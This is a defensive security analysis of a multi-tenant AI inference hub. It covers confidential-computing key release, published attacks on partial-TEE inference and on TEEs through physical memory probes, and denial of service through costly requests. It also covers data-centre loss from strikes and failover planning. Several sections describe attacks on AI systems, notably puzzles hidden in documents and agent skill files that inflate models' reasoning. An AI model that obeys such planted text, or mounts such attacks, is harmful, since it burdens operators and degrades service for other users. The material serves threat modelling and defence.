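2. When the server starts, its hardware measures the startup software, the operating system and the program by computing a hash of each.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a document containing the measurements and the public key.
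4. The program sends the document to a key service, which holds the key to the encrypted weights.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this TEE can open it.
6. The TEE decrypts the key and then the weights.

A tenant can check the same document and then encrypt a prompt so that only the TEE can read it. If the tenant skips this check, or if the hub decrypts prompts at the gateway, the operator can read the prompts, even though the hardware may still protect the model.

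| Who needs protection | From whom | What the design provides |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Operator | Only an approved program receives the key to the weights |
| Model owner | Tenant | The tenant receives only answers, but can still use them for distillation |
| Tenant | Operator | Prompts and answers stay encrypted outside the TEE |
| Tenant | Model owner | The tenant can check that the program doesn't save or forward prompts |
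| Operator | Tenant or model owner | Little protection, because the operator can see less of what they do |

If a hub hides prompts from its operator by letting only the trusted execution environment (TEE) read them, the gateway can't filter them, search them for distillation campaigns or send repeated text to the right cache. Those functions have to move into the TEE, which adds to the code that everyone must review.

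Confidential computing also doesn't stop the cache and traffic leaks. A program inside a TEE may still share a cache between customers and so answer repeated prompts faster, and anyone watching the network can still see the size and timing of its encrypted answers.

Much of the protection depends on the key service. If it runs in the model owner's ordinary cloud account, someone who steals an administrator's login can change the rules and release the key to another program. Researchers may also find a flaw in an approved program. An attacker could then start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw, so the key service must reject programs as soon as the operator retires them.

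### Designs that protect only part of the work

Some systems keep a small part of the computation in a TEE and send the rest to an ordinary accelerator, because running the whole model inside the TEE was slow or impossible. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke several of these designs, assuming that the TEE itself was perfect and that the attacker controlled everything else on the machine.

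One design, TransLinkGuard, scrambles the order of the weights and keeps the correct order secret. At one step, the TEE has a list of numbers *a* and needs the accelerator to multiply it by a table of weights *W*. It adds random noise *m* and puts the numbers in the scrambled order. The accelerator does the multiplication, and the TEE removes the effect of the noise:

(*a* + *m*)*W* − *mW* = *aW*

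The TEE needs *mW*, but calculating it from scratch for each request would defeat the purpose of using the accelerator. The practical version therefore prepares a few noise lists *m*₁ to *m*_K in advance, along with their effects, and mixes them in new proportions for each request. The mixture can vary in only *K* independent directions, even though it looks random. An attacker who watches enough requests can work out those directions, separate the noise from the data and recover the secret order.

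Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take just over three hours. The attack also worked on models with 405 billion parameters.

The same weakness allowed an attack on Soter and TSQP, which check whether the accelerator returns correct results. Both systems mix test inputs with known answers into the real data. Because the test inputs came from a fixed, prepared set, the attacker could recognise them, return the correct answers and alter all other results.

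Most of these designs are meant for models on customers' own devices, but the operator of a hub with older accelerators might consider one for the same reason. Using new noise for every request would fix the flaw but lose most of the speed. Full protection on the accelerator is safer where the hardware supports it.

### Physical access in a rented facility

A person who can open a server may be able to defeat a complete TEE. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory to record the data passing between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

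The recorded data was encrypted, but the same value at the same address always produced the same encrypted result. The researchers used these repetitions to extract secret keys from TEEs on Intel and AMD processors, including keys that sign attestation documents. An attacker with the signing keys can produce a valid document for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also showed that such an attacker could make an AI workload appear to have NVIDIA's protection when it didn't.

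Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a company that keeps its servers in its own guarded building and worries about remote intruders. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to ensure that attacks by a machine's owner or operator are not "economically or logically viable".

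In a rented facility, however, the people with physical access are often the people the model owner or tenant wants protection from. At the example hub, the operator's technicians can open any server and control its operating system, which the attack requires. A landlord, a repair contractor or a state with legal power over the site could get the same access. A $1,000 device is cheap compared with a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the Consortium's economic test fails for the most valuable models.

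Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that, for models needing Security Level 4 or 5, RAND requires trusted execution environments that resist physical attacks. Processors whose makers exclude such attacks from their threat models don't meet that requirement on their own, so the site has to make up the difference with locked racks, cameras, tamper-evident seals and maintenance by at least two people.

The key service also needs to check which machine sent a request. Attestation proves that a genuine processor signed the document, but not where that processor is. An attacker could buy a server, extract its signing key at home and use it to request the example hub's weights. The model owner can prevent this by keeping a list of every processor's identity, recorded when the operator installs it, and refusing all others. The list won't help if someone extracts the key from one of the hub's own servers,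 so the owner should also cancel a processor's approval whenever it leaves the rack for repair.

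## Denial of service through costly requests

A customer can also harm other tenants, without reading or altering anything, by using up the capacity they need. On an ordinary website this usually takes a flood of traffic, because serving each page takes little work. The social network Bluesky confirmed that a flood disrupted it for roughly 24 hours in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack* (2026). A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack sends traffic from many machines at once, so blocking one of them does little to stop the attack.

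Attackers can flood a serving hub too, but they can also send a few requests that each cost far more than usual. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of one request as

*C* ≈ *κ* × (*L*_in + *L*_r + *L*_out)

where *κ* is the cost per token, *L*_in is the length of the prompt, *L*_r is the length of the model's reasoning and *L*_out is the length of its final answer. The sender chooses the prompt, but the other two lengths depend on what the model writes, so the gateway knows only the maximum cost when it accepts a request. The formula is too low for very long answers, because the server has to read the cache of all earlier tokens to produce each new one.

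Guo and Tomlinson add that an attacker could interrupt the live data that some training jobs depend on, which concerns renters more than API customers.

### Using up the example hub's spare capacity

At its normal load, the example hub has 300,000 output tokens a second to spare. If the average answer is 500 tokens, slightly longer than in the traffic Nixon and colleagues recorded, the hub normally handles 1,400 requests a second. An attacker can use up all the spare capacity by adding 15 requests a second, each with a 20,000-token answer.

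Memory may run out sooner. Suppose each request receives 50 tokens a second, the KV cache takes 150 kilobytes per token, and each of the 200 model servers has 200 GB left for caches after loading the weights. Normal prompts contain 5,800 tokens.

| Measure | Normal | Added by the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a second | 1,400 | 15 | 1% |
| Output tokens a second | 700,000 | 300,000 | 43% |
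| Cache per server, if the attacker's prompts are short | 63 GB | 45 GB | 71% |
| Cache per server, if each of those prompts has 30,000 tokens | 63 GB | 180 GB | 286% |

With the long prompts, each server would need 243 GB for caches but has only 200 GB. Memory would run out at about 11 of these requests a second, with almost a quarter of the spare token capacity still free.

The damage builds up gradually. With short prompts and 20 requests a second instead of 15, demand would exceed capacity by 100,000 tokens a second. After ten minutes the backlog would be 60 million tokens, which the whole hub would take one minute to process. Staff therefore have a few minutes to respond if they monitor tokens and memory as well as the number of requests.

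### From sponge examples to forced reasoning

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues published work on "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. Two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process, according to a summary of an early version of the work in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that sponge examples increased the time and energy used by some language-processing models about 30-fold. A single input also increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

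Later attacks on chatbots tried to delay the token that ends an answer. Attackers can also exploit reasoning models, which spend more tokens on problems that seem to need more work. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated puzzles in documents that a model reads while answering someone else's question. The model worked through the puzzles in its hidden reasoning and then usually answered the question as well as before. The attacker doesn't need an account at the hub, only a way to change a web page or file that the hub's customers' programs will read.

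Of the nine models Kumar and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1 had the largest increase in reasoning tokens, 46-fold, on simple questions about a supplied text. The multiple is high partly because o1 normally used only 160 reasoning tokens on these questions. Under attack it used about 7,400. Planted text with the same effect would use up the example hub's spare capacity if it appeared in about 41 requests a second, or 3% of normal traffic.

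They also tested coding agents by planting puzzles in skill files, which are instructions an agent loads for a particular task. Reasoning tokens rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed all their tests.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. On one set of questions, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 2,200 for the older o3-mini. But on another set, GPT-5 used 2,900 and o3-mini used 4,900, so the trend is less clear than they suggest. The attack worked on both models. The experiments counted tokens but didn't measure how much the attack slowed other users' requests.

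Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that cause long reasoning. Across ten models, including versions of Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, these prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions did. On one of the models, filters that checked both the prompts and the start of the answers caught only 1.6% of the attacks.

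*FragToken* (2026) objects that such attacks increase resource use only for the malicious requests, so ordinary traffic dilutes the effect. This is true of the average resource use per request, but dilution gives less protection to a hub with limited spare capacity, as the example hub shows with a 1% rise in requests.

### Filling memory and blocking the queue

Long answers don't always delay other customers much, because continuous batching lets short requests start and finish while long ones are still running. Wang, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on vLLM and accelerators with 48 GB of memory. Even when half to three quarters of the requests were malicious, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

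This protection fails when cache memory fills up. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so a request that needs more memory than is free delays every smaller request behind it. If the requests already running need more memory than remains, the server interrupts one of them. It later recomputes that request's cache or copies it back from ordinary memory, which leaves less time for producing new tokens. An attacker who keeps memory nearly full can cause these interruptions repeatedly with fairly small requests.

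Wang and colleagues compared this kind of attack with ExtendAttack, an earlier method that only lengthens reasoning. The table shows the average wait for the first token on a single accelerator.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack | Memory attack with ordinary prompts | Memory attack using ExtendAttack's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s |
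| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s |

The delays with ordinary prompts were about 75 times the normal wait for Qwen3-8B and 742 times for Gemma3-12B. Each run cost less than a dollar at the token prices the researchers assumed. Their description of earlier attacks as "largely ineffective" is too strong, because ExtendAttack alone delayed two of the three models by more than ten seconds.

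These slowdowns apply to a very small server. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over four accelerators and kept the attack at the same strength, the delays fell sharply, and eight accelerators neutralised the attack. A hub with many servers should be harder to overload, unless its scheduler sends all requests with the same opening text to one machine. An attacker could then overload that machine with a small share of the traffic, so the scheduler should also route requests based on how busy each machine is.

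A customer can also push other customers' caches out of memory, which slows their next requests. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) describes a legitimate client that does this by repeatedly sending prompts with new opening text. Separate caches don't prevent this if they all share the same memory. The paper's remedy lets any customer borrow idle memory, but it records which customer caused the memory pressure and removes that customer's cache first when space is short.

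### Who pays

At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the attack on the example hub would cost $10,800 an hour. RAND's budgets would fund it for less than six minutes for an OC1 attacker ($1,000), about 56 minutes for OC2 ($10,000), and almost four days for OC3 ($1 million). An attacker who pays the full price is buying the hub's unused capacity, so the operator loses money mainly through poor service to other users.

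These costs don't limit an attacker who uses stolen or free accounts. The owner of a stolen key gets the bill unless the hub waives the charges, and the hub pays for free accounts. Liu and colleagues point out that a flat monthly subscription has a similar effect, because the customer pays the same amount however long the model reasons.

When an attacker plants text in a document to trigger costly requests, the company whose program reads the document is billed for them. The company's account will look like the source of the attack, and blocking that account would cut off the victim. The hub should tell the company which requests became unusually expensive so that it can find the document responsible.

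Filtering the documents is difficult. Three commercial or open-source detectors of malicious instructions missed the puzzles that Kumar and colleagues planted. Filtering or paraphrasing the text with another model removed the extra reasoning in some tests, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 0% and 50%.

### What the controls do to heavy users

Limits on requests per minute are a poor defence because the attack adds few requests. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) found that these limits can also make a hub refuse a customer's request while accelerators are idle.

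A token budget measures the computation a request needs more directly. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (2026) describes a gateway that adds the prompt's length to the maximum answer length and admits the request only if the total fits the customer's remaining allowance. A program that allows 20,000 tokens for answers but normally gets 500 would set aside 40 times the output it needs. Honest developers therefore have to choose realistic maximums, and the gateway should return unused tokens as soon as an answer ends.

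Per-account budgets don't stop an attacker who has enough accounts. If every account at the example hub had a daily limit of $100, an attacker would need about 2,600 accounts to use up the spare capacity all day. OpenAI found more than 15,000 accounts in one distillation campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). That campaign aimed to copy the model, not to interrupt the service, but it shows that attackers can gather accounts on this scale. A hub can apply a joint budget to accounts that share a payment method or owner, though resellers and large companies may then need exceptions.

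Output caps limit the damage from each request. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time, and they replaced 10% of ordinary questions with malicious prompts.

| Maximum answer | Computing time used by the attack | Fall in ordinary requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

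About ten percentage points of each fall would happen even if the malicious prompts used no more compute than the questions they replaced. The simulation also left out batching and used short factual questions as the ordinary traffic, so it probably overstates the harm to a busy hub. The comparison between caps is still useful. With a cap of 4,000 tokens at the example hub, the attacker would have to send 75 requests a second instead of 15, but the cap would also cut off honest customers' long proofs, reports and programs.

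A hub can offer a lower cap by default and a higher one to customers who have paid reliably for some time. *SMTrap* (2026), which uses logic problems to cause long reasoning, recommends limits for tasks likely to require extensive search. It also suggests routing requests by how much computation they are expected to need. Separate servers for long-running requests would keep them from delaying short ones, but honest users with hard problems would wait longer.

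Fair queuing shares capacity when customers ask for more than the hub can provide. The Virtual Token Counter, introduced in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, adds up the input and output tokens each customer has used and serves the customers with the lowest totals first. *Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts alone are a poor measure of fairness because they don't capture everything customers and operators care about. For example, two customers may receive the same number of tokens, but one may wait much longer.

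Fair queuing also favours an attacker with many small accounts. Suppose the example hub had 5,000 honest accounts requesting a total of 700,000 tokens a second, and an attacker had 15,000 accounts requesting 30 each. Equal sharing would give the attacker all 450,000 tokens and leave 550,000 for honest customers, and the heaviest users would face the largest cuts. Dividing capacity by paying organisation would help if the hub could identify which accounts belonged together. Wang and colleagues also warn that a very strict fair queue can starve legitimate users who need long prompts.

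To protect memory, the hub can limit how much cache one customer holds and let small requests go ahead of a large one that is waiting. A customer analysing long documents would need a higher limit. The large request should gain priority as it waits, so that small requests don't delay it forever.

Admission control decides which requests may start when capacity is short. In the token-pool design, the hub admits a request during a shortage only if its priority is higher than that of the lowest-priority request already running. This protects urgent work, but low-priority customers may get no service during a long attack. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (2024) proposes throttling users only when the system is overloaded, so heavy users can still use spare capacity in quiet periods.

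Reserved capacity gives selected customers a guaranteed share. Suppose the example hub reserved 480,000 tokens a second for customers who normally use 400,000. The remaining customers, who normally use 300,000, would share the other 520,000. An attacker could then use up the spare shared capacity with 11 long requests a second instead of 15. The reservation protects a hospital or emergency service well, but it makes the remaining customers easier to attack.

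### What providers have confirmed

OpenAI said in November 2023 that outages of ChatGPT and its API came with abnormal traffic consistent with a DDoS attack. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and restricted new registrations as its chatbot was becoming popular worldwide. Neither company said the attackers used requests that took unusually large amounts of compute.

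Many outages have causes other than denial-of-service attacks. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at about the same time, and users sent more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceX blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre for Grok's problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers identified no common cause.

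DeepSeek had another partial outage in October and said it was investigating the cause. IBTimes Australia's *DeepSeek Down?* notes that users had seen "server busy" messages in earlier months, which suggests overload but doesn't show where the load came from.

The evidence for costly-request attacks comes mainly from experiments. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses these attacks, because they can look like ordinary overload and providers often explain outages in a sentence or two.

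### Telling an attack from overload

When a service becomes more popular, requests and tokens usually rise together. The attack on the example hub would instead raise the average answer length from 500 tokens to about 707. Other warning signs are many answers that reach the maximum length, caches that fill quickly, and heavy use by new accounts. An honest customer who launches a coding agent or runs a large evaluation can produce the same pattern, so staff should contact established customers before blocking them.

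Customers' own programs can prolong an outage if they resend every request that times out, especially when the server keeps working on answers nobody is waiting for. The hub should stop generating an answer when the customer disconnects and tell programs to wait longer before retrying after each failure.

Staff can act before they know the cause by lowering the default output cap, delaying low-priority work and enforcing token budgets more strictly. They can wait to close accounts until they have checked who is sending the costly requests and which documents those requests contain.

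## Losing a whole site, and whether to concentrate or spread capacity

A hub overloaded by compute-heavy requests recovers soon after the requests stop. If the building burns or is attacked, the operator may need months to replace it, and some customer data may be lost for good.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

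Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to 100 kilometres apart, so that a power failure, fire, earthquake or flood shouldn't disable two of them at once. Armed attack isn't among the dangers it lists. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3. The Bahrain region lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

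Amazon had built its redundancy for the loss of one zone, but in the UAE two had failed. Its storage service, S3, spreads data over several zones and recovers automatically if one fails, AWS's *Regional services* explains. The third zone kept running, although some of its services depended on the damaged zones, according to status messages reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Backup power didn't help at mec1-az2 because the fire department switched off the generators as well as the main supply, 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports. Water from firefighting caused more damage.

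The outage disrupted virtual servers, storage, databases and the console that customers would have used to move their systems elsewhere. Amazon worked first on S3 and DynamoDB, a database service, because many of its other services run on them. Tom's Hardware lists disruptions at three large UAE banks, the delivery company Careem and the data company Snowflake. In its status notices, *AWS Outage* (2026), the software company Red Hat told users of a service it runs on Amazon's cloud to restore their backups in another region.

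On September 15, Amazon said it couldn't restore data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in mec1-az2, one of its UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Amazon began advising Bahrain customers to leave after the first zone there failed in March, so they had some weeks before the second failed. If both zones had failed on the first day, only customers with copies elsewhere would have kept their data.

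### What carries over to AI sites

These were general cloud sites, but AI sites are at least as exposed. They draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed, known addresses, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, which describes research from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. AI equipment is also harder to rehouse, because a rack of accelerators uses 30 to 250 kilowatts and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centres can't run such racks without being rebuilt.

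A model is easier to save than a bank's records, though. The example hub's weights rarely change, and the operator could copy them to a new site within a few minutes over a fast link. Finding another 200 model servers would take far longer. Renters' checkpoints and customers' stored files change every day, so they would be lost without recent backups.

The strikes on Yandex, a Russian internet company, are a closer example. Ukrainian drones hit three of its data centres between October 8 and 11, 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that two of them shut down completely, and those two housed the company's three supercomputers for training AI models.

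UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays a claim by the outlet T-invariant that cooling with outside air had drawn soot into the racks and caused short circuits. Yandex later said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an interest in reporting no damage, but even by its account the machines were still offline on October 26, more than two weeks after the strikes, so undamaged accelerators were of no use without a working site.

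### Other ways to lose a site

An attacker can also shut down a site through its power and cooling controls, which leaves less evidence of who did it. Suppose each of the example hub's 250 servers gives off 10 kilowatts of heat and the cooling system holds 10,000 litres of water. If someone switches off the chillers while the pumps keep running, the water warms by 10°C in less than three minutes. The accelerators would soon slow down or switch themselves off, which would stop the service but probably not damage the hardware.

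Staff can't repair a control system in three minutes, so the chillers and pumps need safe limits that no remote command can override, and staff need a way to run them by hand. The operator should keep the building's control network separate from the networks tenants use, and enable contractors' accounts only for planned work.

Training jobs can strain the power supply even without an attack, because thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and then resume. Meta reported in 2024 that power use in its Llama 3 training cluster could change by tens of megawatts in an instant. A tenant with enough accelerators could cause such swings on purpose, so the operator should limit how quickly a job's power use can change, or install batteries to absorb them.

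Grid problems can also affect many sites at once. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power at almost the same time, which removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The switch was meant to protect each site, but such a large drop in demand can destabilise the grid they all rely on.

A site with power and cooling is useless if its network links fail, and two cables from different companies give little protection if they share a duct. A hub that handles only text can keep a cheap spare link. At normal load, the example hub receives about 320 megabits of prompts per second and sends about 22 megabits of answers, so a 1-gigabit link along a separate route would carry both. The spare link needs the same egress limit as the main one, or a thief could use it to get around the limit.

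Sites in different places can also fail together because they share software. In October 2025, Amazon's largest region, in northern Virginia, failed without any physical damage. According to Amazon, one copy of the program that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses applied an outdated plan, and another copy then deleted that plan as obsolete, which left DynamoDB with no address.

Amazon restored the address in less than three hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual servers, which relies on DynamoDB, had lost track of many of the machines it managed, and it took about 11 more hours to recover fully. Many services went down, including the AI search engine Perplexity. Customers elsewhere in the world had problems too, because some global functions, including changes to login permissions, depended on Virginia.

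Virtual servers that were already running mostly kept working. The same was true of a smaller fault in Tokyo in November 2026, when AWS reported connection problems only for new or modified machines in one zone. A recovery plan that depends on starting new servers may therefore fail when the operator needs it. Keeping spare servers running with the model loaded is safer.

The example hub's operator can limit shared failures by updating one site at a time and waiting between sites. If all three sites use one login service, each also needs an emergency account that works without it. These accounts are valuable to attackers, so any use of one should set off an alarm.

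### How much spare capacity failover needs

Failover means moving a failed site's work to the remaining ones. In this invented example, the operator's three sites each run at 70% of capacity and together produce 2,100,000 output tokens a second. If one site fails, the other two must each handle 1,050,000, or 105% of capacity. If two fail, the last one must handle all 2,100,000, or 210%.

More generally, suppose *N* equal sites each run at a fraction *u* of their capacity and *k* of them fail. Each survivor then runs at

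*u* × *N* / (*N* − *k*)

This can't exceed 1, so the highest safe load is

*u* = (*N* − *k*) / *N*

With three sites, the limit is about 67% to survive the loss of one and about 33% to survive the loss of two. The example hub's 70% is slightly above the first limit and more than twice the second.

Each site would need 210 model servers instead of 200 to carry today's traffic after losing one site, which is 30 more in total. Each would need 420 to carry it after losing two, which is 660 more in total, and most of them would normally be idle. An operator that won't pay for the 660 can decide beforehand which customers to serve if two sites fail, since the last site's 200 servers could still handle about 48% of normal traffic.

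These limits apply to the busiest hour. If traffic peaks at 20% above its average, the average load must stay below 56% for the hub to survive losing one site. The remaining sites also need some margin for extra processing, because they don't have the lost site's KV caches.

With more sites, each can safely run closer to its capacity:

| Equal sites | Highest load to survive losing one | Highest load to survive losing two |
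|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Not possible |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Yandex had six data centres by Antoniuk's count, and drones hit three. If the six were equal, which they aren't, the remaining three could carry the full load only if all six normally ran at 50% of capacity or less. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a source familiar with Yandex's systems, who said that losing one site isn't necessarily critical, losing two causes serious problems, and losing three could endanger core services.

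### Concentrate or spread?

Spreading capacity does better in the table, but extra sites help much less if one event can disable them all. Suppose each of the three sites has an independent 2% chance of being lost in a given year, and a lost site stays lost for the rest of that year. The chance of losing at least two is about 0.12%. If there is also a 0.5% chance of an event that disables all three, such as a war or a faulty update, the figure rises to about 0.62%. Most of the risk then comes from the shared cause, and another site in the same country with the same software would barely reduce that risk. Yandex's three damaged sites were in different regions, but drones reached all of them within four days.

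The targets of recent attacks are nevertheless spreading out their capacity. Yandex says it is moving to a more distributed infrastructure, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the UAE is considering replacing a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus with a network of data centres across the country. A single strike would do less damage to such a network, but all its sites would still be exposed to the same war.

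The main argument for concentrating capacity is that it makes model weights harder to steal. An operator with one site can put its best security staff there, search everyone at one entrance and watch one set of network links. Every additional site needs the same protection, and a thief can choose the weakest. If each well-guarded site had a 1% chance a year of having the weights stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft would be about 3% with three sites and 10% with ten. If stretching the same security budget over ten sites raised the chance at each to 2%, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%.

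However, concentration also makes a site a more valuable target. A state that wouldn't mount an OC5 operation against one small site among ten might mount one against the only site, where an intruder could reach every customer's data as well as the weights. The 1% figure could therefore be too low for a single large site. The case for concentration depends on whether better protection at one site outweighs the extra effort attackers would put into it, and there is no good public data on either.

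The parties also have different stakes. A model owner can't recall stolen weights, but an outage ends when capacity returns, so the owner has reason to prefer a few well-guarded sites. A hospital that depends on the hub loses little if someone copies the model, but a day without service may harm it badly.

The operator of the example hub could prepare for the loss of a site by dividing its existing 600 model servers among four sites instead of three. If it lost one, the other three would run at 93% of capacity, so it wouldn't need to buy more servers. The number of running copies of the weights would stay the same, but the operator would have a fourth building to guard. Alternatively, it could buy 30 servers for the existing three sites. If the weights are valuable enough to attract state attackers, buying the servers is probably better.

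An operator can also concentrate some models and spread others. It can run a closed model at a few guarded sites and keep an encrypted backup far away, with the key stored somewhere else. Models whose weights anyone may download can run at many small sites, because a thief gains nothing by copying them. Inference is easier to spread than training because any site with the model can answer a request. A large training job is harder to divide among sites because its accelerators exchange data constantly.

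### What customers can do

A customer should first make sure its backups don't depend on its main provider. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) describes Pulse, a dating app whose 8,000 users lost access when drones hit Yandex. Pulse had kept its backup database in Yandex's cloud too, and couldn't reach it.

Yandex eventually restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It said the other 2.84% belonged to customers with no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that Yandex Cloud has since turned backups on by default. This helps customers who forget to set them up, but a copy with another company also protects against the failure of the whole provider. Customers can't count on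 compensation. Yandex waived its cloud charges for October, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026), but Antoniuk reports that it also changed its terms to exclude liability for drone strikes.

A contract with a second AI provider lets a customer switch when the first fails, but only if the second has spare capacity. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the head of an Amazon partner company on how scarce inference capacity already is. Suppose the example hub's operator lost all three sites and its customers turned to a rival of the same size, also running at 70% of capacity. The rival could spare 900,000 tokens a second, or 43% of the 2,100,000 those customers need. Customers who had been paying the rival to reserve capacity would be served first.

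The second provider may also share the first one's weaknesses, such as renting machines from the same cloud company or facing the same enemy. Yandex arranged for three rival clouds, including VK Cloud, to take in its customers. By October 23, drones had also hit a server farm belonging to VKontakte, a social network in the same group as VK Cloud, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). A different model may respond differently to the same prompts, so a customer should regularly send the second provider a small share of its real work, although this gives another company access to the customer's text.

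A smaller model on the customer's own machines keeps working without an internet connection. A model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes about 8 GB, which fits on a single graphics card. It may be good enough to sort messages or summarise short notes, but it will probably do worse on long documents or difficult programming. It also needs maintenance, and staff should use it from time to time because it may otherwise not work in an emergency.

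Some work can wait until the service returns, such as transcribing recordings that a hospital has saved. But Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that the strikes also disrupted services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Because that monitoring can't wait, the device needs a way to show its readings and sound its alarms without any data centre.

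## Ranking the threats and choosing controls

The example hub's team has listed more threats than it can afford to fix at once. It can rank them by estimated average yearly cost, or it can choose the strongest attacker the site has to withstand and close every route open to that attacker. The two methods can lead to very different budgets.

### Ranking by expected loss

Expected loss is the number of times a threat happens in a year, multiplied by the damage each time. The figures for the example hub are invented:

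| Threat | Times a year | Damage each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 0.005 (a 0.5% chance) | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Gateway breach | 0.2 (a 20% chance) | $20 million | $4 million |
| Overload | 4 | $500,000 | $2 million |

Theft ranks first. The method also helps in choosing controls, since a control is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose separating the gateway's keys and logs costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a breach. This reduces the expected loss by $2 million, and it would still pay for itself if the true chance of a breach were above 10%.

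The team can count overloads in its own records. It can also make a reasonable guess about gateways, since attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. For theft, it has almost nothing to go on. An estimate of 0.05% or 5% is about as easy to defend as 0.5%, and the ranking depends on which one the team picks:

| Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss a year | Rank among the three | Saving from halving the chance |
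|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1 million | Last | $500,000 |
| 0.5% | $10 million | First | $5 million |
| 5% | $100 million | First, at 25 times the gateway breach | $50 million |

A control that halves the chance of theft for $3 million a year is therefore either a waste of money or a bargain, depending on which estimate is right. Averaging the three estimates gives 1.85%, or $37 million a year, but nearly all of that comes from the highest one. Even an owner who would notice any theft couldn't soon tell from experience which estimate is right, because the chance of ten years without one is 99.5% at the lowest estimate, 95% at the middle one and still 60% at the highest.

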